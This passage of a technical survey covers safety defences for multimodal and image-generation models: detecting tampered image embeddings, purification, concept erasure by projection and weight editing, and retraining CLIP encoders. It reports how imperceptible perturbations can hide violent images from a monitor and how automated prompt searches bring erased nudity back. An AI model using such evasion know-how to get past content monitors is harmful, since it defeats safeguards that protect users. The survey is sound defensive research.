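LAT, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, lowered average harm but gave no protection against the strongest attack. AMRA, which disguises the activations linked to refusal, had the lowest harm score, but only about half of its responses were coherent, so ranking the defences by harm alone would be misleading.

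The defender must also avoid blocking harmless requests. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, steering every prompt towards refusal blocked 86% of benign prompts. Adding a detector to decide when to steer reduced this to 12%, the same as for the undefended model. Han and Takahashi observe that a successful defence is harder to demonstrate than a successful attack, because its benefits must be weighed against over-refusal and lost ability. Attackers face a weaker constraint, since they usually need the altered model to remain capable only for the tasks they care about.

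The adversary's advantage is smaller against a hosted service, because a failed attempt can alert the provider and get the adversary's account closed. The adversary still needs only one success, but it may have to come early. Failed attempts on downloaded weights don't carry these risks.

These differences affect what researchers should publish. Barez and colleagues recommend working with a deployed model's developer to fix its weaknesses before releasing a detailed analysis, and testing safeguards against adversaries who know exactly how they work. They don't recommend restricting interpretability research, because openness lets others check results and find hidden failures. Brugere and colleagues published the failures of existing defences, arguing that practitioners would otherwise rely on protection that doesn't work. Keeping a direction secret is most useful for a hosted model, since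 anyone who has a model's weights can usually compute the direction.

### Inputs that land in the wrong place

An attacker doesn't always need to know a harmful direction. In a joint embedding space, changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can move its embedding close to that of unrelated text. Such changes could hide a violent image from a monitor by moving its embedding among those of harmless images, or cause a false alarm by moving a harmless image's embedding among those of violent ones.

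In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) measured how tampering changes image embeddings in ImageBind, which places images, text and several other modalities in one space. Tampered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.11 with their originals and 0.72 with the unrelated text the attacker targeted. A separate classifier still labelled 77% of the tampered images correctly, compared with 85% of the originals, so most of the visible content had survived. Photographs and their captions have an average similarity of about 0.30 in CLIP, so an unusually close match between an image and a text may be a sign of tampering. However, ImageBind may have a different normal range, and a detector based on this idea would need to be tested against attackers who adapt to it.

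Position can be misleading because the contrastive loss only trains an encoder to place the images and captions in its training data correctly. It does not directly constrain where the encoder places the many possible images that nobody would photograph or post online. Position is therefore good evidence of meaning for ordinary inputs, but not for inputs designed to mislead the encoder.

#### Signs of tampering

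Tampered images may still differ from ordinary ones as a group. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary embeddings are concentrated along a few dominant directions. Under assumptions based on this, they show that tampering increases an image's expected distance from a randomly chosen clean embedding. Their detector therefore uses measures such as an image's average distance to the nearest clean embeddings. Defenders don't need to know which concept the adversary was aiming for, but they do need a clean reference set.

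*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that compares an image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food and other subjects. A small classifier looks for unusual patterns in the similarities and checks whether they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. The detector's AUROC was above 95% in most standard tests on frozen CLIP-type models. When the attacker took the detector into account, its average AUROC fell to 79% on one dataset and 84% on another. Distance-based detectors scored between 65% and 75% in the same comparison. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report better results for distance-based detectors, including against adaptive attacks, so their reliability probably depends on how the test is set up. The same concern applies to adaptive tests of the hyperbolic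 detector described later.

Linear probes give some idea of where tampering takes effect inside CLIP. In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained probes for simple colours and shapes on each layer of a CLIP-based classifier of fruit and vegetables. When they altered a photograph of a lemon so that the classifier called it a tomato, the last layer's probe for an oval shape gradually stopped responding, and its probe for a sphere began to respond. The sphere probes in the first layer and a middle layer hardly changed. When they altered a lemon so that the classifier called it a banana, the probes for yellow stayed the same throughout, as expected, since both fruits are yellow.

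This suggests that disagreement between early and late probes could reveal tampering. But the researchers were not confident that their probes measured the intended concepts, and thought that the late appearance of "sphere" might come from how they had labelled the images. Their method also requires labelled concepts in advance, and the comparison makes sense only for concepts that early layers already represent, which may include colour but probably not violence.

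#### Restoring the right position

One response is to retrain the encoder so that tampering has less effect. *RLBind* (2025) describes a method that trains CLIP to give a tampered image nearly the same embedding as the original. If $z$ and $z'$ are the unit-length embeddings of the original and tampered images, then for any unit-length caption embedding $t$,

$$|z' \cdot t - z \cdot t| \leq \|z' - z\|$$

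Keeping the two image embeddings close therefore limits how much the similarity to any caption can change, so the defender doesn't need to guess the adversary's target. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues caution that training models against tampering takes a lot of computing power and often reduces performance on ordinary inputs.

Akbarian and colleagues leave ImageBind unchanged and clean the image before ImageBind processes it. They pass the image through a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an image and reconstructs it with some random variation. The reconstruction should keep the visible content but lose the slight changes that caused ImageBind's error. They repeat this ten times, run the rest of the system on each version, and take the most common answer.

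To test whether the embeddings had the right content, the team used another model to generate a new image from each embedding and a classifier to label the result. The table gives the share of first-choice labels.

| Treatment | Untampered images: correct label | Tampered images: correct label | Tampered images: adversary's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% |
| JPEG compression | 37% | 25% | 0% |
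| Random geometric distortion | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| One reconstruction | 43% | 22% | 0% |
| Ten reconstructions and a vote | 46% | 43% | 0% |

All four treatments, including ordinary JPEG compression, stopped the adversary's label from appearing. The full method's advantage was that it recovered the correct label about as often as the system did on untampered images. Most of this advantage came from the vote, since a single reconstruction did slightly worse than JPEG compression. Even without tampering, the system lost much of its accuracy when it generated a new image from the embedding, so these percentages are only limited evidence about the defence.

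The images in the table came from an existing benchmark, so nobody had designed them to survive reconstruction. In a separate test, Akbarian and colleagues gave the adversary access to the autoencoder. Every attempt failed within the computing limit, and most ended with a similarity to the target text below 0.19. Without the autoencoder, the similarity generally exceeded 0.8. Because the search was limited, these failures don't prove that no misleading image exists. Akbarian and colleagues note that MagNet, an earlier autoencoder defence, remained vulnerable to adversaries who knew it fully and adapted to it.

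The defence may also be slower than the reported time suggests. The team report 0.3 seconds for the autoencoder, less than 2% of the 18.3 seconds that the rest of the system takes. This doesn't seem to include running the rest of the system on all ten versions, which the vote requires. One reconstruction was enough for describing images in text.

The main results cover one joint model and tampered images from ImageNet categories, so they don't show how well the method would work on harmful content or other modalities. Purification also can't replace a harm detector. If it works, it moves the embedding of a violent photograph disguised as a harmless one back among those of violent images, but a monitor still has to recognise the photograph as violent.

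## Erasing a harmful concept by projection

Concept erasure changes vectors so that a chosen concept can no longer be read from them. The simplest method removes the part of each vector that lies along the concept direction. Let $x$ be an embedding and $d$ a concept direction of unit length. The aim is to make the score along $d$ zero while changing $x$ as little as possible. Movement at right angles to $d$ doesn't affect the score, so the smallest edit has the form $x' = x - \alpha d$. Since $d \cdot d = 1$, setting $x' \cdot d = 0$ gives $\alpha = x \cdot d$, and therefore

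$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

This is an orthogonal projection. It flattens the space along $d$, so a 768-dimensional space keeps 767 dimensions.

### The worked example after projection

In the earlier example, $d$ was about $(-0.22, -0.22, 0.95)$. Projection changes the four captions as follows.

| Caption | Before | Score along $d$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | −0.31 | (0.73, 0.53, 0.29) |
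| Kitchen | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | −0.31 | (0.53, 0.73, 0.29) |
| Street with a fight | (0.64, 0.48, 0.60) | 0.32 | (0.71, 0.55, 0.29) |
| Kitchen with a fight | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.32 | (0.55, 0.71, 0.29) |

The safe and harmful captions now have the same mean, about $(0.63, 0.63, 0.29)$. No flat boundary can separate them, because it would have to put their means on opposite sides.

A nonlinear rule can still separate the safe captions from the harmful ones. The first two coordinates differ by 0.20 in the safe captions and by 0.16 in the harmful ones, because adding the fight shrank the scene's part of the vector. A rule that labels a caption safe if these coordinates differ by more than 0.18, in either direction, classifies all four captions correctly. Even a flat boundary can classify three of the four correctly.

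The projection also moved the safe captions about as far as the harmful ones (0.31 against 0.32). It moved both "a street with a fight" and "a street" to a point roughly halfway between them, rather than turning the first into the second. An image generator trained on the original embeddings would therefore receive an altered vector even for a harmless prompt.

Rescaling the vectors to length one, as CLIP does, partly undoes the erasure. The third coordinate becomes 0.3099 for both safe captions and 0.3111 for both harmful ones, so a threshold between these values separates the groups again. Noise might hide such a small difference in real data, but a defender should still test the vectors in the form the next system receives.

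### Mean projection, INLP, LEACE and SPLINCE

*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear erasure succeeds, meaning no linear classifier can do better than a constant answer, if and only if every class has the same mean vector. "Better" here means a lower average convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, so a boundary that gets three captions out of four right doesn't contradict the theorem. A linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every vector were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, that replacement leaves the classifier nothing to distinguish the classes by. If they differ, the classifier can use the difference to lower its loss.

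*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) introduced mean projection, which meets this condition in one step by removing the direction of the difference between the class means. The worked example uses this method. An older method, INLP, from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier, removes its direction, and repeats the process on what is left. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension.

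The earlier lighting example shows why INLP needs several rounds. The concept shifted vectors by $(1, 0)$, lighting scattered them along the diagonal, and the best classifier had weights $w \propto (5.5, -4.5)$. Removing $w$ leaves a single dimension in which the class means still differ by 0.63, and another classifier can use that difference. A second round would remove that dimension too, leaving no dimensions at all.

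Real embeddings have more dimensions to spare, but the extra rounds may achieve little. In experiments on gender bias, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* compared mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP. INLP did better on one measure of bias, but adding random projections after either mean projection or the first eight rounds of INLP gave similar results. The later rounds were therefore probably not removing subtler traces of gender.

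LEACE also equalises the means, but changes the vectors as little as possible on average. For a yes-or-no concept, with $\delta$ as the difference of class means, $\mu$ as the overall mean and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the vectors, its formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot (x-\mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

LEACE measures the concept with the weights of a linear classifier, $w$, and then moves the vector along the difference of means, $\delta$. Pahde and colleagues recommended the first direction for detecting a concept and the second for changing it. In the worked example the two directions coincide, so LEACE gives almost the same result as mean projection. The directions differ in the lighting example, where LEACE uses the second coordinate to estimate how much of the first coordinate is due to lighting, and keeps that part.

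SPLINCE, derived in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), is the smallest edit that equalises the means and also preserves the covariance between the vectors and a label the user wants to keep. Suppose this label is brightness and varies equally with both coordinates. The table shows the three methods applied to a centred vector $(x_1, x_2)$ when the classes are the same size.

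| Method | Result | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | $(0,\; x_2)$ | 0.80 |
| LEACE | $(0.82\,x_2,\; x_2)$ | 0.43 |
| SPLINCE | $(x_2,\; x_2)$ | 0.45 |

All three results depend only on $x_2$, so they contain the same information. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier trained afresh on the edited vectors, without a penalty on large weights, will make the same predictions whichever of the three methods was used. The choice matters when the system that uses the vectors is frozen, as Stable Diffusion is, because a smaller or better-aimed edit should do less damage.

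SPLINCE can't preserve a label if its covariance with the vectors lies along the same direction as the erased concept's. If an encoder used a single direction for both gore and surgery, no linear method could erase one and keep the other.

#### Traces within a subgroup

A milder overlap, in which the erased concept is statistically associated with a useful label, also limits erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defender then can't hide the concept from linear classifiers both in the data as a whole and within each value of the label while keeping the label linearly detectable.

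Suppose that blood is the erased concept and "surgery" is the label to keep. If blood is hidden within each group, then surgical images have one mean, $m_1$, with or without blood, and other images have another, $m_0$. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of images with blood that show surgery, and $\pi_0$ the share among images without blood. The difference in means between images with and without blood is then

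$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

Hiding blood in the data as a whole requires this to be zero. Blood is more common in surgical images, so $\pi_1 \neq \pi_0$. Therefore $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and the linear signal for surgery disappears.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on photographs of celebrities, using four vision encoders and 85 pairs of attributes. Traces of the erased attribute remained within subgroups for all four encoders. Checks on the whole dataset differed more from checks within subgroups when the two attributes were more strongly associated. In chest X-rays, they tried to erase information about whether a chest tube was present while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. Chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the edited vectors did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. Their variant of LEACE, which equalises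 the means within each subgroup, recovered most of the accuracy on the diagnosis that ordinary LEACE had lost.

They also point out that a linear probe trained on the data used to fit LEACE scores exactly 0.5 by construction, so that score is not evidence that LEACE protects new data. None of these tests involved harmful content, but the proof applies to any associated pair.

### Removing a concept from a prompt

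In a text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion, the text encoder produces a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of one). An image network then turns random noise into a picture over many steps, using these vectors at each one. A defender can edit the vectors before the image network receives them.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, subtract the concept from the whole sequence:

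$$e' = e - \hat\rho\,(e_{\text{concept}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

Here $e$, $e_{\text{concept}}$ and $e_{\text{empty}}$ are the embeddings of the prompt, the concept's name and an empty prompt. The number $\hat\rho$, between 0 and 1, estimates whether the prompt contains the concept. It is the cosine similarity between $e$ and the difference in brackets, passed through a steep S-shaped curve.

In the worked example, subtracting the average difference, $(-0.14, -0.14, 0.6)$, from the street with a fight gives $(0.78, 0.62, 0)$, which is very close to the original street and closer than the result of projection. But subtracting the same vector from the harmless street gives $(0.94, 0.74, -0.6)$, which is farther from the original than projection would have left it. The method therefore depends on an accurate estimate from its detector.

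To erase several concepts, Xiong and colleagues embed the detected names together as one phrase, because subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately, for example, would twice remove the features that all birds share. They report that the method reduced explicit content to a single detected instance in their test, with little loss of image quality.

#### Why projection works less well with T5

SAFREE also leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It identifies tokens close to a "toxic" subspace and projects them away from it. Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE*, argue that this suits CLIP's text encoder, which tends to give different concepts separate linear directions, but not T5, the text-only encoder in many later generators. T5's vectors are crowded into a narrow cone, and each token's vector also encodes much of its context. In a prompt about a naked woman, the vector for "woman" also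 represents nudity, so removing the concept from the vector for "naked" isn't enough. Even when they projected every token, the nudity was only partly removed, with some clothing added.

Their measurements support this. The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to detected nudity. I2P contains prompts from the web, and Ring-A-Bell contains prompts designed to get around safeguards. The figures for SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3 are for the method without its negative prompt, a separate instruction about what to avoid.

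| Generator and prompts | No defence | SAFREE | CGCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (CLIP), I2P | 36.4% | 12.4% | 4.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (CLIP), Ring-A-Bell | 97.2% | 74.7% | 3.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (T5), I2P | 31.9% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (T5), Ring-A-Bell | 83.9% | 76.8% | 2.8% |
| FLUX (T5), I2P | 38.6% | 37.8% | 8.1% |
| FLUX (T5), Ring-A-Bell | 97.2% | 87.9% | 0.7% |

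Projection with CLIP removed about two thirds of the nudity from ordinary prompts, but projection with T5 removed hardly any. Even with CLIP, it failed against most of the adversarial prompts.

CGCE replaces the fixed direction with a small classifier, trained on 1,000 pairs of prompts from a language model. Each pair has one prompt with the concept and one without it. If the classifier's probability for the concept is above 0.5, CGCE changes the embedding in the direction that lowers that probability fastest, with larger changes to the tokens most closely related to the concept. One or two steps are usually enough. Because the classifier is nonlinear, this direction can differ from prompt to prompt.

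Prompts below the threshold pass through unchanged, which largely protects image quality, but the classifier wrongly flagged 7.2% of ordinary captions with CLIP and 11.3% with T5. An adversary who optimised prompts against the classifier might also succeed more often than the attacks in these benchmarks. Anyone running the generator on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

### Editing the generator's weights

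A weight edit is harder to leave out because it is part of the model. The edit usually changes the matrices that convert text vectors into the form the image network uses. If $W_0$ is such a matrix, replacing it with $W_0(I - dd^\top)$ has the same effect as projecting every text vector first.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a more flexible edit. As Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, it chooses the matrix $W$ that minimises

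$$\sum_{i}\|Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j}\|Wp_j - W_0p_j\|^2$$

The vectors $c_i$ represent the concepts to erase, $c_i^*$ their harmless substitutes, and $p_j$ the concepts to keep. The first sum makes the model treat each harmful concept like its substitute, and the second penalises changes to the concepts to keep. An exact formula gives the best $W$, so UCE needs no training and no images.

UCE's weakness is that it minimises the total error across erased and kept concepts, so it can damage the kept concepts somewhat if that improves erasure enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the more a kept concept overlaps with the erased one, the greater the minimum damage to it.

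#### UCE on two generators

Poppi and colleagues compared their retrained encoder with other methods, including UCE. They measured the share of generated images that either of two classifiers flagged as harmful, across seven kinds of harm.

| Generator | Prompts | Unedited | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P | 38.1% | 24.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ViSUv2 | 25.4% | 14.4% |
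| SDXL | I2P | 33.6% | 38.8% |
| SDXL | ViSUv2 | 33.4% | 50.0% |

UCE reduced harmful images on the older generator but increased them on SDXL. On the I2P prompts, the largest increase was for sexual content, from 17.1% to 34.1%. On the ViSUv2 prompts, the rates for the seven kinds of harm ranged from 10% to 43% before the edit and from 43% to 55% after it. The rates may have become this similar because the edit damaged the images and the classifiers flagged the damage regardless of the prompt. Whatever the cause, an edit that works on one generator can fail on another, even though both use CLIP text encoders.

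The measured benefit also depends on the test. Nguyen and Patel counted only nudity and found that UCE lowered its rate for I2P prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 36.4% to 6.2%, a far larger reduction than in the broader comparison.

#### Protecting the other concepts

The double-projection method makes the protection of kept concepts a strict requirement. It first projects the harmful concept $c$ onto a space spanned by harmless concepts, which gives the substitute $c^*$. It then finds the part of $c$ at right angles to every kept concept, $c_\perp$, and changes the weights by

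$$\Delta W = \frac{W_0(c^* - c)\,c_\perp^\top}{\|c_\perp\|^2}$$

A kept concept has a dot product of zero with $c_\perp$, so the edit doesn't affect it. For the harmful concept, $c_\perp^\top c = \|c_\perp\|^2$, so the edit makes its output exactly equal to the substitute's. But the edit can still change concepts missing from the list. If most of $c$ lies within the kept space, $c_\perp$ is short, and dividing by its squared length makes the edit large. This could easily happen with nudity, which overlaps with ordinary concepts such as people, skin and beaches. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on objects and artistic styles, where the overlap may be smaller.

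*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar constraint when erasing nudity and violence. It estimates the directions that matter for ordinary captions and confines the edit to the remaining ones. It restricts the edit more in the image network's shallow layers, which handle texture and edges, than in its deep layers, which represent whole concepts.

On I2P prompts, HOSE reduced the number of exposed body parts detected from 560 to 116, compared with 159 for UCE and 98 for the related method RECE. These totals include feet, bellies and armpits. For female breasts alone, HOSE left 56 detections and UCE left 38, so HOSE's lower total doesn't mean it removed more explicit content than UCE. HOSE had a clearer advantage in image quality, with an FID of 34.9 compared with 38.6 for UCE and 32.6 for the unedited model (lower is better).

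The same work shows a direct trade-off between the two goals. Applying the stricter shallow-layer limit at every layer left 178 detections and an FID of 31.3, while applying the looser deep-layer limit at every layer reduced detections to 54 but worsened FID to 40.3.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, multiply the weight matrix by a rotation (possibly with a reflection) instead of adding a correction. In a small experiment, halving the weights hardly affected pictures of a cat, while rotating them together changed what the pictures showed. Rotating each column of the weights separately ruined the images. The method therefore uses the single rotation that best moves harmful concepts away while keeping others in place, and it can edit up to 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds. However, "erasure" overstates what the edit does, because a rotation is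 reversible and destroys no information. The edited layer still gives the harmful concept a distinct output, which the rest of the network interprets differently.

#### Low-rank removal in video models

Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, apply projection to the activations of video generators. They average the difference in activations between unsafe and safe inputs over just five pairs, and build the projection into the next layer's weights. Because this difference may also contain harmless concepts such as "woman", they restrict it to a subspace where unsafe and safe inputs differ a lot but neutral inputs, such as dogs and trees, vary little.

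The average share of unsafe videos fell from 48.9% to 12.6% on the generator Open-Sora and from 68.1% to 9.9% on ZeroScope. SAFREE reduced the ZeroScope figure only to 43.1%. A standard measure of video quality hardly changed on either generator. Most of the improvement came from the simple average difference. For pornography on Open-Sora, the average difference lowered the rate from 44.7% to 18.0%, and the subspace lowered it further to 13.4%.

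Results varied by concept. On ZeroScope, 10.2% of videos for violent prompts were still unsafe, compared with 22.2% for prompts about animal abuse. Projection can also change an input without the concept, because its dot product with the concept's direction can be nonzero, as the harmless captions in the worked example show. This contradicts Facchiano and colleagues' statement that the dot product is zero and such inputs stay unchanged.

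### How often erased concepts return

Tests with ordinary prompts overstate how completely a concept has been erased. The next table gives more results from Nguyen and Patel for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. UnlearnDiffAtk is an automated search for prompts that bring back an erased concept. ESD and STEREO are methods that retrain the generator, and STEREO also searches for ways the concept could return and erases those too.

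| Method | I2P prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| ESD | 8.6% | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| UCE | 6.2% | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| SAFREE | 12.4% | 74.7% | 81.0% |
| STEREO | 0.8% | 4.2% | 28.2% |
| CGCE | 4.6% | 3.9% | 27.5% |

UCE prevented most nudity from ordinary prompts, but nearly three quarters of the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts still produced it. Even the two strongest defences failed against more than a quarter of these prompts. The same attack recovered Van Gogh's style every time against UCE and 24% of the time against CGCE.

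If a concept had been erased from a generator, no prompt could produce it. These results are closer to suppression, since the usual prompts no longer produce the concept but the generator can still draw it. The *LEACE* theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what a linear classifier can read from a set of vectors, not what a deep network can produce from them.

One reason for the gap is that a concept can have more than one direction. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, removed a single vector for a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Other known vectors with cosine similarities of 0.6 or more to the removed one also stopped working. But a new search soon found another vector that produced the concept, with a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the known vectors. Attacks still succeeded 85.3% of the time after two such vectors were erased together, but only 3.2% of the time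 after three were erased.

They therefore treat a concept as a subspace and retrain the generator to map it onto a nearby harmless concept, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. Mapping gives the model a definite replacement, whereas pushing a concept away in no particular direction can damage unrelated images. Their concepts were narrow, such as characters, celebrities and dog breeds. Three directions may be far too few for violence, which covers many kinds of scene.

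An erased concept can also return through the image network's learned associations. Xiong and colleagues found that this sometimes happens even after they remove the concept from the prompt's embedding. As an optional remedy, they check the finished picture with an image detector and, if it detects the concept, generate the picture again with a stronger subtraction.

Violence seems especially hard to remove. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, HOSE cut detections of exposed body parts from 231 to 19, but its rate on the broader measure of harmful images fell only from 44.4% to 20.0%, while UCE's rate was 13.6%. Wei and colleagues attribute this weakness to violence being abstract. It has no fixed visual cues and is spread over several subspaces, so an orthogonal projection can't isolate all of it. They add that their edit changes only how the image network reads the text, and the network's later visual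 features can rebuild what remains of the concept.

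## Retraining the encoder to move harmful inputs towards safe ones

Projection edits every vector by the same rule, whereas retraining teaches the encoder from examples. A developer gives the encoder many harmful inputs, each with a harmless target, and adjusts the weights until the encoder places the harmful inputs near their targets. Because the encoder is nonlinear, it can learn to move "a street with a fight" to "a street" while leaving "a street" where it was, which the projection in the worked example could not do.

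This approach has developed in three steps. Safe-CLIP, first posted in 2023, moves each unsafe item towards a safe partner. SafeR-CLIP (2025) chooses better partners, and ShieldCLIP (September 2026) moves only the items that are actually unsafe. All three aim for the same condition. Let $E$ be an encoder during retraining, $E_0$ a frozen copy of the original, and $c(z)$ a harmful input $z$ with the harm taken out:

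$$E(z) \approx E(c(z)) \approx E_0(c(z))$$

The first part means that the encoder ignores whatever is harmful in the input. The second keeps harmless inputs in their old positions, so Stable Diffusion and LLaVA can use the new encoder without retraining. No perfect cleaning function $c$ exists, so researchers use pairs of harmful and harmless inputs instead.

### A safe partner for each unsafe item

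For Safe-CLIP, Poppi and colleagues built the ViSU dataset from captioned COCO photographs. They fine-tuned a language model to rewrite each caption to include one of twenty kinds of harm, then used an image generator to make a picture from the new caption. This gave 165,000 sets of four items: a safe photograph $x$, its caption $y$, an unsafe caption $y'$ and an unsafe image $x'$. Training treated every $y'$ and $x'$ as unsafe, although participants who checked 1,000 sets judged 89.6% of these captions but only 73.2% of these images to be unsafe.

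Safe-CLIP adds up four losses. In the table, $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders during retraining, and $f_0$ and $g_0$ are their frozen originals. $\mathcal{C}(a,b)$ is a contrastive loss like CLIP's own, with $a$ and $b$ as the matching pair.

| Loss | Role |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{C}(g(y'), f_0(x)) + \mathcal{C}(f(x'), g_0(y))$ | Redirects unsafe items towards safe ones in the other modality |
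| $-\cos(g(y'), g_0(y)) - \cos(f(x'), f_0(x))$ | Redirects unsafe items towards safe ones in the same modality |
| $-\cos(g(y), g_0(y)) - \cos(f(x), f_0(x))$ | Preserves the positions of safe items |
| $\mathcal{C}(g(y), f_0(x)) + \mathcal{C}(f(x), g_0(y))$ | Preserves the match between safe images and captions |

In the worked example, the street with a fight has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the plain street. The second loss therefore starts at −0.80 for this caption and would reach −1 if the two embeddings coincided. The third loss starts at −1 for the plain street and rises if training moves its embedding.

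The redirection losses are necessary. When Poppi and colleagues used unsafe captions to search a mixed collection of safe and unsafe images, the matching safe photograph came first for 2.0% of captions with CLIP, 1.6% after retraining with the preservation losses alone, and 8.0% with Safe-CLIP. The figure was also 1.6% for a CLIP-type model trained on web data that its developers had filtered to remove unsafe content.

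### The nearest safe alternative

According to *SafeR-CLIP*, part of the damage that Safe-CLIP does comes from poorly matched safe targets. ViSU pairs a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with one about a cake next to some fruit, and a caption about a theft from a cash register with one about a snowboarder in mid-air. Safe-CLIP's contrastive redirection loss also pushes each unsafe item away from every other safe item in the batch, even if one would be a better match, such as a child sitting at a table with food.

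SafeR-CLIP therefore uses the original text encoder to find the safe caption in the whole dataset that is closest to the unsafe one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_j}\cos\left(g_0(y'),\, g_0(y_j)\right)$$

The photograph that belongs to $\hat{y}$ becomes the target for the unsafe image. SafeR-CLIP also replaces Safe-CLIP's first loss. For images, the new version is

$$\log\left(1+e^{\cos(f(x'),\,g_0(y'))\,-\,\cos(f(x'),\,g_0(\hat{y}))}\right)$$

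and captions have a matching version. The loss falls as the unsafe image becomes less similar to its unsafe caption and more similar to the safe one. If these similarities are 0.30 and 0.20, the loss is 0.74, and if they are the other way round, it is 0.64. No other safe captions appear in the formula, so this loss doesn't push the image away from them. Training begins with the pairs that are most alike and adds harder ones later.

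The effect on general ability is clearest in zero-shot classification, where CLIP assigns an image to the class whose name has the closest embedding. The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets as each change is added.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% |
| Retrained on safe pairs only | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% |
| Safe-CLIP with the new redirection loss | 56.4% |
| The same, with the nearest safe targets | 58.6% |
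| The same, with easy pairs first (SafeR-CLIP) | 60.2% |

Retraining on ordinary captions alone lowered the score by 7.0 points. Redirection lowered it by another 15.1 points for Safe-CLIP and another 7.1 for SafeR-CLIP, so the three changes roughly halved the loss from redirection. However, SafeR-CLIP still lost 14 points in total.

The 1,000 closely matched pairs from the same project form a test set called NSFW-Caps. An unsafe caption in it might only add a handgun to a description of a vase of flowers. With SafeR-CLIP, the matching safe photograph ranked first for 79.5% of unsafe captions, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP and 3.8% for CLIP. On ViSU, SafeR-CLIP's rate was only 27.9%. It probably scored higher on NSFW-Caps because each unsafe caption there repeats most of the safe one.

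### Moving only what is unsafe

Better targets don't help if the item being moved was already harmless. For ShieldCLIP, Poppi and colleagues built a second dataset, ViSUv2, with separate safety labels for each generated caption and image. Its 195,000 sets are based on photographs from COCO and Flickr30k. To keep the unsafe captions close to the originals, they chose each harmful concept at random from the 50, out of 578, nearest to the safe caption in CLIP's space.

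The language model Llama-3.1-8B labelled the captions. Two classifiers labelled the images: NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which covers a wider range of inappropriate content. An image counted as unsafe if either classifier flagged it.

| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs | What training moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | Both |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | The caption |
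| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | The image |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Neither |

In 47.7% of the generated pairs, at least one item was safe, and Safe-CLIP's method would have moved it anyway. For example, adding the concept "dumb" to a caption about a baseball player produced an offensive caption but an ordinary picture of baseball.

The labels are imperfect. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and their majority verdict matched 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the image labels. The sample had equal numbers of the four kinds of pair, so labels assigned at random would have matched about half the time. If caption and image errors are independent, both labels are correct for only about 70% of such pairs, and the rest are treated at least partly wrongly in training.

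ShieldCLIP applies preservation losses to the real pairs and to generated items labelled safe. It applies the cosine redirection loss only to items labelled unsafe. Two further contrastive losses deal with how the generated caption and image relate to each other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{C}(f(x'),\, g_0(y')) & \text{if only the image is unsafe}\\ \mathcal{C}(g(y'),\, f_0(x')) & \text{if only the caption is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

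$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}} = \mathcal{C}(g(y'),\, f(x')) \quad \text{if both are unsafe}$$

The first loss moves the unsafe item towards its safe partner, whose embedding stays fixed. For example, an offensive caption paired with an ordinary picture of baseball moves towards that picture. The second loss keeps an unsafe caption and its unsafe image matched while both move. These two losses are each weighted 0.25 in the total, and the redirection loss and the two groups of preservation losses are each weighted 0.1.

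Poppi and colleagues trained both methods on both datasets to find out whether the data or the losses mattered more. The table gives the share of harmful images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts.

| Method | Trained on ViSU | Trained on ViSUv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 8.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | 7.4% | 3.5% |

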